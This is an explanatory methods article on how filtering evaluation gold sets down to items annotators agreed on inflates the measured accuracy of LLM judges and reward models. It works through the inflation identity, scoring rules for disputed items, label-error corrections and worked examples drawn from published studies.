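# Estimating how much consensus filtering inflates measured evaluator accuracy

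## What consensus filtering removes and how to define the inflation

Consensus filtering means testing an evaluator only on cases where human annotators agreed on the right answer. AI researchers often do this when they build tests for models that grade the output of other models. The cases they leave out tend to be the difficult ones, so the evaluator usually scores higher on the remaining cases than it would on all of them. The inflation is the difference between those two scores, in percentage points.

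### Evaluators, gold sets and votes

An evaluator is any person or model that judges work, such as a teacher marking essays. LLM judges and reward models are also evaluators. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to score an answer or choose the better of two, while a reward model learns from human choices to score responses. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so an unnoticed weakness in the reward model can end up in the chatbot.

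To measure an evaluator's accuracy, a test builder needs items with known answers. For most of what evaluators judge, such as which script is better or whether a medical reply meets a guideline, nobody can look up the answer, so the builder has to ask people. Several annotators vote independently on each item, and the most common vote becomes the majority label. The items and their labels form the gold set. The evaluator's accuracy is the share of items on which its verdict matches the label.

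An item's votes carry more information than its label. The agreement level of an item is the share of its annotators who chose the most common label, so a 5–0 vote gives 100%, a 4–1 vote gives 80%, and a 3–2 vote gives 60%. An item is disputed if its agreement level is below 100%.

Zhang and Su (2026), in *DramaGrow*, published an unusually complete set of votes. They had language models write short Chinese drama serials and wanted to know which LLM judges could pick the better of two versions. Five raters, none of them an author, compared 135 pairs without knowing which model had written each version. They were unanimous on 81 pairs, split 4–1 on 33 and split 3–2 on 21, so 40% of the pairs were disputed. The disputed share is much higher in UPHELD, a data set described in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026). Five people labelled each conversation turn,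 and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

### The common filters

A consensus filter keeps an item only if enough annotators agree on its label. The strictest rule is unanimity. The grammar-correction study *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) applied it to pairs of corrections. Three LLM judges voted on each pair, and the researchers kept only the 3–0 pairs. The voters were models, and the remaining pairs were used to train a reward model rather than to build a gold set, but the rule works the same way in both cases. The researchers found that unanimous votes matched human preferences better than single judges or majority votes did, which is the usual argument for being strict. However, unanimity can discard a lot of data, and on UPHELD's votes it would discard three quarters.

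A supermajority rule is milder. Zhang and Su required at least four of five votes, which left 114 pairs for measuring accuracy. They set the other 21 aside but kept the votes and the raters' reasons, a practice more builders could adopt.

The share of items a consensus rule discards also depends on how many answers the annotators can choose from. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, built a gold set for models that look for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Three experts marked each solution. If they differed, the builders added a fourth expert and then a fifth, if needed, to get three who named the same step. Five voters always produce three matching answers on a yes/no question, but a solution may have ten steps, and votes can scatter over them in patterns like 2–2–1. The builders discarded about 30% of the solutions. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar gold set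 for logical and scientific reasoning, used three annotators and two rounds in which they could answer each other's objections. It dropped a solution if all three still gave different answers, and it reports an overall discard rate of about 15%.

Other builders drop ties. A tie can mean either that an annotator judged two responses equally good or that an even number of annotators split down the middle. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested LLM judges on 1,000 items from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, using the physicians' majority vote as the label and excluding ties. The physicians were answering a yes/no question (does this reply meet the criterion?), so a tie there can only mean that they divided equally, which is the most disagreement an item can have.

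*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same reward model with and without ties in the "equally good" sense. The model scored 73.68% without ties and 65.36% with them. The 8.3-point gap can't be attributed entirely to closer calls, because including ties also makes the model choose among three answers instead of two. The builders had already discarded 15% of instances over conflicting preferences, so even the version with ties was filtered.

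Ties aren't random either. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied how many human votes it takes to tell two chatbots apart and found that ties are concentrated in comparisons where people only slightly prefer one side. Lee still discards ties because they don't show which side people prefer, but calls the result a best-case analysis, a label few test builders give their accuracy figures.

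The last common rule keeps only strong preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies chatbots that remember things about their users. The 87 participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two responses to each, one written with access to their stored memories and one without. They could rate either response "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, along with other bad data, 821 judgments remained, of which 148 were ties and 673 favoured one response.

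Each pair was judged only by the person whose memories were involved, so the researchers could not measure agreement between annotators. Instead, they measured each person's consistency by having ten participants judge 75 of the pairs again after three days. Participants preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". Citing this low consistency, the researchers tested their models only on the 291 "much better" pairs. Their own reward model scored 72.8% on these pairs, and GPT-5.2 as a direct judge scored 58.1%.

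This is weak evidence for setting aside more than half of the 673 preferences. With 29 and 46 repeats, a 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, even treating the ten people's answers as independent. The remaining pairs are not entirely reliable either, since people failed to repeat a "much better" verdict about a quarter of the time. Still, the result is in the expected direction, and the team published the numbers behind the decision.

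Builders also apply filters in sequence. *VL-RewardBench* (2024), a test for reward models that handle images as well as text, used small models to find challenging pairs and then had people check them for ambiguity and errors. This reduced 3,785 pairs to 932 with "clear, unambiguous preference labels".

### Why builders filter

They give a serious reason, which is that a disputed item may have no usable label. If an evaluator sides with the two against the three, it may be wrong, the minority may have a point, or the majority may only reflect who happened to take part. Counting such a verdict as an error adds noise to the score and may be unfair.

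Zhang and Su tested how often each possible three-person panel from their five raters would have reached the same verdict as all five. The smaller panels always agreed with the full five on 5–0 and 4–1 pairs, but they reversed the verdict 30% of the time on 3–2 pairs. When Zhang and Su instead left out one rater at a time, the 3–2 pairs became 2–2 deadlocks in 60% of cases. They concluded that four out of five is the smallest majority that can survive the loss of any one rater.

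The conclusion is correct, but these percentages come from arithmetic, not from anything specific to drama. Five people can form ten panels of three. In a 3–2 split, three of those panels contain both dissenters, who outvote the third member, so any 3–2 item in any data set gives 30%. The calculation shows that a 3–2 label is fragile, but it cannot show whether these 21 pairs were toss-ups or hard cases with a better answer that only three people spotted.

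Evidence suggests that difficulty accounts for much of the disagreement among experts. In the gold set of Zheng and colleagues, the first three experts agreed immediately on 66.7% of faulty solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 47.8% for the hardest olympiad-level set. These figures cover only solutions that made it into the gold set, but the discarded 30% probably follow the same pattern. The experts also had the reference solutions. A step in a proof is normally either right or wrong even when experts disagree about it, so in this field at least, filtering for agreement removes many items that do have an answer.

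So filtering produces both cleaner labels and an easier test. The two effects can be hard to separate afterwards, but measuring their combined size is much simpler.

### The inflation identity

Suppose a pool holds N items and a filter keeps a fraction r of them. Call r the retained share. The evaluator has one accuracy on the survivors, the kept accuracy, and another on the items that the filter took out, the removed accuracy. Among the survivors it gets r × N × kept accuracy items right. Among the rest it gets (1 − r) × N × removed accuracy items right. Adding these and dividing by N gives its accuracy on all the items before filtering:

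full-pool accuracy = r × kept accuracy + (1 − r) × removed accuracy

Now subtract the full-pool accuracy from the kept accuracy. The kept accuracy appears once whole and once multiplied by r, so a fraction (1 − r) of it remains, and the result is

inflation = kept accuracy − full-pool accuracy = (1 − r) × (kept accuracy − removed accuracy)

This arithmetic holds for any rule that divides a pool in two, provided every removed item has a label to score against. The majority label will do for now, although it is a separate question whether a verdict that matches three voters out of five should count as correct.

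The inflation equals the share of items removed (the discard rate) multiplied by the accuracy gap between kept and removed items. A filter that drops 2% of the pool cannot inflate a score by more than 2 percentage points, even if the evaluator gets every dropped item wrong. A filter that drops half the pool causes no inflation if the evaluator is equally accurate on both halves. Estimating the inflation therefore requires both the discard rate and the accuracy gap.

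For example, an invented gold set has 1,000 items, each with yes/no verdicts from five annotators. The proportions are close to those in the drama data, but the accuracies are made up.

| Vote | Items | Evaluator accuracy | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 600 | 92% | 552 |
| 4–1 | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| 3–2 | 150 | 60% | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 84.2% | 842 |

A unanimity filter keeps the 600 items in the top row, so r is 0.6 and the kept accuracy is 92%. The evaluator gets 290 of the 400 removed items right, or 72.5%. The gap is 19.5 points, and 0.4 × 19.5 gives an inflation of 7.8 points, which matches the difference between 92% and the full-pool accuracy of 84.2%. Filtering roughly halves the measured error rate, from nearly 16 mistakes per hundred verdicts to 8.

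With a four-out-of-five rule, the filter keeps 850 items, and the evaluator gets 752 of them (88.5%) right. Its accuracy on the removed items is now 60%. The gap between the two accuracies widens to 28.5 points because the filter removes only the most disputed items, but the inflation falls to 4.3 points because there are so few of these items.

Accuracy gaps of this size occur in real data. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* reports that the best LLM judge set-up on UPHELD matched the annotators' winning label with a score of 0.93 where all five agreed, 0.80 where three or four did, and 0.755 where only two did. If those scores are treated as accuracies, accuracy on the items a unanimity filter removes must be between 75.5% and 80%. With three quarters of the items removed, the inflation is roughly 10 to 13 points.

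### Different evaluators, different inflation

The retained share is the same for every evaluator tested on a data set, but the accuracy gap depends on the evaluator. The same filter can therefore inflate the measured accuracy of two evaluators in the same results table by quite different amounts.

In the memory study, the pool is the 673 one-sided preferences. The 291 "much better" pairs are 43% of it, so each point of difference in accuracy between the kept and removed pairs adds 0.57 points of inflation. The published accuracies cover only the pairs that the team kept. If we assume, for illustration, that every model scored at chance (50%) on the other 382 pairs, the team's own reward model, which scored 72.8% on the kept pairs, would have an inflation of 12.9 points. Skywork, an off-the-shelf reward model that scored 52.9% when it had the user's memories to read, would have an inflation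 of only 1.6 points because it was already close to chance on the kept pairs. The team's model leads Skywork by about 20 points on the kept pairs, but under this assumption it would lead by fewer than 9 on the full pool. Filtering can therefore exaggerate the difference between a good evaluator and a poor one, as well as the accuracy of either.

Filtering can inflate accuracy less when it removes fewer items. Zhang and Su removed 21 of 135 pairs, or 15.6%. Their best judge scored 85.1% on the rest. If it too had dropped to chance (50%) on the 21 removed pairs, the inflation would have been about 5.5 points.

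The inflation can also be negative, because the identity does not require accuracy to be lower on the removed items. For example, a judge that favors long, confident answers may get easy items wrong when annotators unanimously agree that a long answer is padded nonsense, while this preference does little harm on close calls. If the judge scored 75% on the 600 unanimous items of the invented data set and 80% on the other 400, the unanimity filter would understate its full-pool accuracy by 2 points.

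The memory study gives some reason to take this seriously. When the researchers combined GPT-5.2's verdicts over both presentation orders, the model favoured the response written with memories in 67.2% of the "much better" pairs, while users favoured it in 45.0%. A bias like that lowers accuracy on pairs where users feel strongly, and the judge's accuracy on these pairs was barely above the 55.0% it would get by always choosing the response without memories. Without the numbers for the "slightly better" pairs, we can't tell whether the judge did better or worse on them.

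The sign of the inflation is even harder to predict when filters are combined. *VL-RewardBench* selected pairs that small models found difficult, which presumably lowered accuracy for other models as well. Its human checkers then removed ambiguous pairs, which probably raised accuracy again. Accuracy on the kept pairs alone does not show which effect was larger.

### Inflation against the pool and against deployment

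Everything so far compares the filtered score with the score on the original pool. Somebody who is about to put an evaluator to work cares about another number, its deployment accuracy, which is its accuracy on the mix of clear and disputed cases that it will meet in use. Inflation against deployment is kept accuracy minus deployment accuracy. It breaks into two pieces:

kept accuracy − deployment accuracy = (kept accuracy − full-pool accuracy) + (full-pool accuracy − deployment accuracy)

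Filtering causes the difference between kept and full-pool accuracy. The difference between full-pool and deployment accuracy comes from how the builder gathered the items, and it would exist without filtering. This second difference can be positive or negative. For example, accuracy may be lower on a pool full of deliberately awkward cases than in ordinary use.

Medical researchers have long called this problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test looks more accurate than it is if researchers try it only on people who are clearly ill or clearly healthy. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) warn in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that excluding patients with indeterminate or ambiguous results can have this effect, because only "an unrepresentative spectrum of extremes" remains.

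The memory study shows why the two kinds of inflation need separate names. Before any participant saw a pair, the researchers had a language model rank 100 candidate pairs for that participant, and they kept the 15 in which the memories made the most substantial difference to the response. Queries to an assistant in ordinary use aren't selected this way. Many would produce two nearly identical responses, and users would presumably answer "about the same" or "slightly better" more often than these participants did. If the team published accuracy on the 382 slight preferences, a reader could calculate the inflation relative to the pool of 673 but still wouldn't know how well the reward model predicts what users want in ordinary use.

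## Deciding what counts as correct on a disputed item

Estimating the inflation requires deciding which of the evaluator's verdicts on the removed items are correct. Matching the majority label is one of several possible tests, and the choice of test can change the estimated inflation more than the choice of filter does.

### Scoring the same verdicts by different rules

In the invented gold set of 1,000 items, a unanimity filter keeps 600, and the evaluator scores 92% on those. In the table, that score and all the evaluator's verdicts stay the same, and only the rule for scoring the 400 disputed items changes.

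| Rule for a correct verdict | Full-pool accuracy | Inflation against the full pool (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority label | 84.2% | 7.8 |
| Matches a randomly drawn annotator | 80.0% | 12.0 |
| Matches an expert who overturns 40 of the 3–2 labels | 80.2% to 88.2% | 3.8 to 11.8 |
| Matches any label with at least two votes | 90.2% | 1.8 |
| Matches any label with at least one vote | 95.2% | −3.2 |

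The majority label is easy to compute, and anyone can recompute the score from published labels. But it treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, and there is no majority when the votes tie. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition on four data sets of offensive or abusive language that kept every annotator's vote. When the votes tied, the organizers picked the single label at random. For one of the data sets, three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three people from a control group judged tweets about Brexit. Whenever the two groups split completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the control group did not, but labels picked at random don't preserve that pattern.

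Scoring the evaluator against a randomly drawn annotator measures how often a person who sees the verdict would agree with it. On a 4–1 item, a verdict for the majority scores 0.8 and a verdict against it scores 0.2. The evaluator agrees with the majority on 80% of these items, so it scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The same calculation gives 52% on 3–2 items. This measure suits uses such as a content filter, whose users won't all share the majority's view. However, an evaluator that matched the majority on all 1,000 items would still score only 89% and show 11 points of inflation, so the 12 points in the table shouldn't be read as a count of the evaluator's mistakes.

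An expert adjudicator may know things that the annotators didn't, which suits mathematics, where a careful expert with a reference solution can settle most disputes. Where annotators differ in their values and not in their knowledge, the expert's judgment has no more authority than another annotator's vote. The effect on the inflation depends on which labels the expert overturns. If the expert overturns 40 of the 150 labels decided by a 3–2 vote, the inflation drops to 3.8 points if the evaluator had disagreed with the majority on all 40, because 40 more of its verdicts become correct, and rises to 11.8 points if it had agreed with the majority on all 40.

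Accepting any defensible label as correct requires deciding how many annotators must choose a label for it to be defensible. If one is enough, both answers to a disputed yes/no item count as correct, so the evaluator can't fail it. Filtering out these items then lowers measured accuracy, so filtering appears to understate the evaluator's accuracy. The rule works better when annotators have many options, such as the steps of a long solution, because the evaluator can still choose a step that no annotator chose.

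The last option is to compare the evaluator with the whole distribution of votes, which requires an evaluator that outputs probabilities. Leonardelli and colleagues did this with cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the evaluator gives less probability to the labels people chose. On a 3–2 item, the penalty is 0.67 for an evaluator that gives the majority label 60% and 0.98 for one that gives it 90%. The inflation identity still holds, since it applies to any average over items, but the result is no longer in percentage points. Even an evaluator that predicted every vote split exactly would score worse on disputed items, because the lowest possible penalty is 0.67 on a 3–2 item and zero on a 5–0 item. Subtracting the lowest possible penalty from each item's score removes this effect and turns cross-entropy into a measure called KL divergence.

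### When more than one rating is right

Votes can be a poor record of what raters think when a rater considers two answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. For example, a comment may be toxic in one cultural setting and harmless in another, or the instructions may not fully define "toxic". Rating indeterminacy differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater can experience it.

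Most test builders make raters pick one answer, a format called forced choice. They could instead let raters mark every answer that might reasonably apply, which produces a response set. Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick "toxic" and 40 pick "not toxic". If everyone is sure of their answer, a judge's rating of "not toxic" contradicts 60 people. If all 100 find both answers reasonable and 60 lean towards "toxic", the same rating contradicts nobody. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice votes can't distinguish such cases unless the task is fully specified, meaning that raters know exactly what to do when several answers fit. A "maybe" option with clear instructions would fully specify the task.

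A unanimity filter removes items on which raters' votes differ, but some of the items it keeps may have no single right answer. Five raters who all find both answers reasonable may happen to lean the same way, and their 5–0 vote puts the item in the "clear" part of the gold set.

Guerdan and colleagues want judges compared with response sets, so that whoever uses the judge can decide how to treat unclear cases. For example, a moderator might block anything that is toxic on some reasonable reading. To find out how much the format matters, the researchers tested eight commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, sampling each model ten times per item. The models handled indeterminacy very differently. When a model rated the fluency of summaries and picked the negative answer, it would also have accepted the positive one in 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

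They then selected judges by various measures of agreement with human ratings and checked how well the selected judges did practical jobs. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight. Yet Mistral Small was the best of the eight at deciding which outputs to block, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency with human decisions was 30% worse. In the fluency task, one way of comparing whole vote distributions led them to select GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs. But on SNLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, a common agreement statistic selected the same judge as the practical test.

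These numbers are uncertain because half of the comparison is simulated. The data sets contained only forced-choice human ratings, so the researchers built human response sets by assuming a rate at which people would also have accepted the answer they didn't pick. They varied this rate over the range they had measured in the models. The 30% figure depends on that assumption, and people may behave differently from the models. The fluency result depends on a different assumption, that people accept only the answer they picked. The proof about forced-choice votes doesn't use simulated raters, and it matters more for consensus filtering.

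In the simulation, selecting judges with 100 paired ratings in both formats worked almost as well as selecting them with complete response sets. For builders who have only forced-choice votes, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a KL divergence that weights each label by its share of the human vote. This metric performed nearly as well until the assumed rate of hidden acceptance reached about 20% to 30%.

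### Separating slips from opinions

Annotators also make slips and change their minds. Guerdan and colleagues leave this to an appendix, but it is the main concern of Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They define an annotator's primary label for an item as the one that person would give most often if they could judge it again and again without remembering earlier answers. Their method tries to recover the primary labels from ordinary votes. For yes/no items it works like this:

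1. Estimate the flip rate p, the chance that a vote differs from the annotator's primary label. Annotators who see an item twice contradict themselves when exactly one of the two votes is a flip, which happens with probability r = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. Clean each item's votes. If a label received a share v of the votes, its estimated share of primary labels is (v − p) / (1 − 2p). Negative results become zero, and the shares are rescaled to add up to one.
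3. Draw at least ten labels per item at random, using the cleaned shares as probabilities.
4. Score the evaluator's single verdict on each item against all the labels drawn for it, using any standard measure.

Their main example is Jigsaw, a set of 1.8 million online comments, each with toxicity votes from four to ten annotators. It includes 100,696 repeat votes. Since people probably flip more on close calls, the researchers estimated p separately for comments with different vote splits. In the group with 55% to 60% of votes on one side, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is 17.6%. A 6–4 vote then becomes roughly 65% to 35%. (The paper lists the result as 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% flips, which is nearly the same once the flips are gone.)

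Correcting for a flip rate of 10% throughout the invented gold set would raise the evaluator's score against a random annotator from 80.0% to 81.2% and reduce the inflation from 12.0 to 10.8 points. Cleaning the votes therefore makes little difference here, because most of the disagreement remains.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label, and so is perfect on every task by the usual scoring. The table shows its scores against individual annotators, before and after cleaning. The Jigsaw scores are ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

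| Task | Raw votes | Cleaned votes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw), ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles, accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages, accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word, accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in photographs, accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

They also trained a real toxicity model, using a popular design from a public competition. Its ROC AUC was 0.973 on majority labels and 0.726 on cleaned ones, and its recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, fell from 82.7% to 49.9%. Even the imaginary perfect classifier reaches an ROC AUC of only 0.734, so better training could hardly raise the model's score. Almost all of the remaining shortfall comes from people disagreeing about what is toxic.

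The researchers checked the correction on 577 comments that at least one annotator had judged three or more times, treating each such person's most frequent answer as the primary label. Cleaning moved the measured accuracy only 27.4% of the way towards the accuracy on these better labels. The estimates are also less reliable for data without repeat votes, where the researchers estimated p by predicting each person's votes from those of similar annotators. On the adult content data, which allow both methods, this method gave a flip rate of 22.6%, against 5.4% from repeat votes. The credibility score of 62.6% is rough because it depends entirely on the prediction method and covers only 50 articles.

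Guerdan's objection applies here too. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no credit for a label that an annotator would accept but not prefer. These scores therefore drop too much on items where many people would accept either answer.

### Correcting for wrong labels

On items that have a true answer, such as steps in a proof, the majority can be wrong. When it is, some of the evaluator's apparent mistakes are actually mistakes in the labels.

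For yes/no items, let a be the evaluator's true accuracy and q the chance that the label is right. A verdict matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. If the evaluator's errors are independent of the label errors, then

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

and solving for a gives

a = (measured accuracy + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

Suppose the labels in the invented gold set are right 99% of the time on 5–0 items, 90% on 4–1 items and 65% on 3–2 items. On the 3–2 items, for instance, a = (0.60 + 0.65 − 1) / (1.30 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.30, or 83.3%.

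| Vote | Items | Measured accuracy | Assumed q | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 600 | 92% | 0.99 | 92.9% |
| 4–1 | 250 | 80% | 0.90 | 87.5% |
| 3–2 | 150 | 60% | 0.65 | 83.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 84.2% | – | 90.1% |

The inflation falls from 7.8 points to about 2.8, which is the corrected kept accuracy of 92.9% minus 90.1%. Using the uncorrected 92% instead would give 1.9 points, but would compare a score on flawed labels with a score on repaired ones. On these assumptions, about 5 of the original 7.8 points came from bad labels, and the evaluator was much better on close calls than it had seemed.

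With more than two possible labels, a wrong verdict and a wrong label can differ, so a single q isn't enough. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) instead uses a table of probabilities, one for each pair of true and recorded labels. Few gold sets have enough checked labels to estimate these probabilities.

### Where the correction breaks down

The values of q above are guesses, and the correction is very sensitive to them when the vote is close. If labels on 3–2 items are right 70% of the time rather than 65%, the evaluator's corrected accuracy on them is 75%, and the inflation is 4.0 points. If they are right 60% of the time, its corrected accuracy is 100%, and the inflation is only 0.3 points. At 55%, the formula returns an accuracy of 150%. The correction also magnifies sampling error. A measured accuracy of 60% on 150 items has a standard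 error of 4 points, and dividing by 0.30 increases it to more than 13 points.

It is better to estimate q by checking a sample. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a data set for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil phone call has finished, one person listened to 197 clips. From these verdicts, the researchers estimated that labels were right 99.3% of the time where their two sources of labels agreed and 93.5% where they differed. The check was small and relied on one listener, three of whose verdicts turned out to be wrong. Still, 93.5% is far above the 50% expected from a coin flip, which suggests that a disputed label can be quite reliable when the underlying question has an answer.

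The independence assumption is a bigger problem. An essay with fluent prose and a hidden flaw may fool both the annotators and the evaluator, in which case their shared mistake counts as a correct verdict. The formula allows for the evaluator and the label both being wrong by chance on about 6% of the 3–2 items. If the actual rate is 15%, the same measured accuracy of 60% corresponds to a true accuracy of 65%, not 83.3%, and the inflation is 5.5 points. With q at 0.65 and no assumption about shared errors, the true accuracy on these items could be anywhere from 25% to 95%.

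Independent errors in yes/no labels always make a better-than-chance evaluator look worse than it is. In *New Metric Formulas that Include Measurement Errors in Machine Learning*, however, Michelucci and Venturini (2022) warn that ignoring errors in natural science data makes models look too good. Shared errors can also make evaluators look better than they are.

Medical researchers face the same problem whenever they judge a new test by an older one. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, work through a hypothetical tongue-swab test for people who seek care for symptoms. The swab detects 68% of the cases found by laboratory culture of sputum, but 80% of those found by Xpert, a rapid molecular test of sputum. It scores higher against Xpert because both tend to miss patients with few bacteria. A language model tested against labels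 from other language models may benefit in much the same way.

The correction is also meaningless if an item has no true answer. For a question of taste or morality, a is undefined, and "the label is wrong" can only mean that other people would have voted differently. *Underperformance or Pluralism* (Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi) argues that scoring against an averaged gold standard may underestimate models on such tasks. That may well be true, but no value of q would correct the score.

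### What happened when people rechecked the labels

Adjudication replaces the guess about q with a second review of the items. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 990 items from three benchmarks. RewardBench contains pairs of responses, JudgeBench contains pairs judged mostly on objective correctness, and HaluEval contains answers that are either supported by given evidence or hallucinated. At least one judge contradicted the benchmark label on 163 items. A member of the team reviewed all of these, plus 20 items on which both judges matched the label, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. A language model then reviewed the same items, and one of the paper's authors settled the 39 disagreements between the model and the human reviewer.

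The table shows what the reviewers decided when both judges contradicted the label, and how GPT-6's lead over JEV changed after the reviewers also ruled on the items where the two judges disagreed.

| Benchmark | Both judges contradicted the label | Reviewers backed the judges | Reviewers backed the label | Undecided | GPT-6's lead, original labels | GPT-6's lead, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
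| RewardBench | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1.3 points | 3.0 points |
| JudgeBench | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 14.6 points | 16.0 points |
| HaluEval | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 | −0.8 points | 2.5 points |

On HaluEval, nearly all of the judges' shared apparent errors came from wrong labels. Replacing those labels with the reviewers' decisions raised JEV's accuracy from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which put GPT-6 ahead. The review changed little on JudgeBench. GPT-6 really was much better there, and the reviewers sided with it on 57 of the 69 items where the judges differed and with JEV on one. The share of apparent errors that come from bad labels can therefore range from almost none to almost all depending on the benchmark, so a value of q from one benchmark shouldn't be applied to the other.

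The label-error formula couldn't have revealed the reversal on HaluEval, because when q is the same for two judges, the one with the higher measured accuracy always has the higher corrected accuracy. The reviewers replaced 28 of the 240 HaluEval labels, which puts q at about 0.883. With that value, the formula gives 98.9% for JEV and 97.8% for GPT-6, although GPT-6 is the more accurate judge. The published error counts imply that JEV had agreed with four of the 28 bad labels and GPT-6 with none, which was enough to put JEV ahead on the original labels.

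Li and colleagues looked for bad labels where a judge had contradicted the label, so their review was unlikely to find bad labels that both judges had matched. In HaluEval, both judges matched the label on 204 items. The team checked six of these and found all six labels correct, but even if 39% of the 204 labels were wrong, a sample of six would contain no errors about one time in twenty. The corrected accuracies may therefore be too high. Li and colleagues stress that the review was not a random audit and that the reviewers belonged to the research team.

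About a fifth of the reviewed items (36 of 183) ended without a decision, because both answers were acceptable, neither was, or the reviewers couldn't tell. These items kept their original labels in the corrected accuracies, so a judge could still lose a point on a pair with two good answers.

### Whether to leave disputed items out

Those 36 items are the best argument for exclusion. In 2009, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman used annotator disagreement to exclude items with unclear answers, according to Leonardelli and colleagues. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) similarly defines a "corrected accuracy", for which people correct wrong labels where they can and remove items where they can't agree on a single label.

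The label-error formula partly supports this. If q is 0.5, a drops out of the equation and every evaluator scores 50% on average. Such items add only noise and shrink the measured gap between good and bad evaluators. Even at 0.65, a 10-point difference in true accuracy shows up as only 3 points. A builder who has evidence that a group of labels is close to random is right to keep them out of an accuracy score.

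A split vote isn't enough to show that an item has no correct answer. In *TamilEOT* the disputed labels were mostly right, and the olympiad problems that divided Zheng and colleagues' experts still had answers. A filter that removes everything below a certain agreement level removes hard items along with unanswerable ones.

Gordon and colleagues object to filtering even where there is no true answer. They argue that it hides opinions users still hold, and that the same kinds of items will turn up after deployment. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) make a similar case for perspectivism, which opposes removing disagreement from data. In the Brexit tweets, dropping every disputed item would remove every case in which the immigrants saw hate and the control group saw none. A hate speech detector could then score well without being tested on those cases.

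This objection also weakens the argument in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that corrected accuracy is a better guide to real-world performance. Repairing wrong labels does bring a score closer to performance in real use, but removing the items people couldn't agree on moves it further away, unless users never bring such items to the model.

Excluding disputed items makes most sense for an evaluator that can pass unclear cases to a person. Its accuracy on clear items is then useful, provided that somebody also tests whether it recognises the unclear ones. A reward model cannot defer unclear cases during training, because it has to score every response it receives.

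## Comparing the same evaluator on filtered and unfiltered sets

After choosing how to score disputed items, a builder who still has them can measure the inflation directly by running the evaluator on the full set and comparing its accuracy with and without those items. The difference shows the effect of the filter only if nothing else changes between the two scores.

### The procedure

1. Recover the discarded items and every annotator's vote. Set aside items that the builder dropped for other reasons, such as a missing response, and leave them out of both scores. If the disputed items are lost, the builder can only put bounds on the inflation.
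2. Choose the scoring rule before looking at any results, including what happens to ties, refusals and unreadable answers.
3. Run the evaluator on all the items with the same model version, prompt and settings.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the full pool from its accuracy on the kept items.
5. Resample the items to get an interval for the difference.

The way a study scores unreadable answers can change the measured inflation. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) excludes invalid answers from accuracy, while *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts them as errors. The second paper's benchmark asks models which of two next steps an AI agent should take, and Grok 4.20 gave no readable answer in 459 of 1,004 attempts. Either rule is defensible, but an evaluator that tends to refuse hard cases will look better on the full pool if refusals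 don't count. Suppose 40 of the evaluator's 110 errors on disputed items in the invented gold set were refusals. Excluding them would raise its full-pool accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7% and cut the inflation from 7.8 points to 4.3.

The settings need the same care, especially the order of the two answers a judge compares. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave GPT-4 pairs of answers that the same chatbot had written to the same question. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Some newer judges, though not all, are much less sensitive to order. Because order matters most when two answers are close, a builder who tests the kept pairs in both orders and the disputed pairs in only one may mistake an order effect for inflation. Reusing an old score for the kept items is also risky because the company that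 hosts the model may have updated the model since then.

### An interval for the difference

Each resample consists of 1,000 items drawn at random from the invented gold set, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. Each item keeps its votes and the evaluator's verdict. Applying the filter to the resample and calculating the inflation gives one result. Repeating this several thousand times gives a range of results, and the middle 95% of them is the interval.

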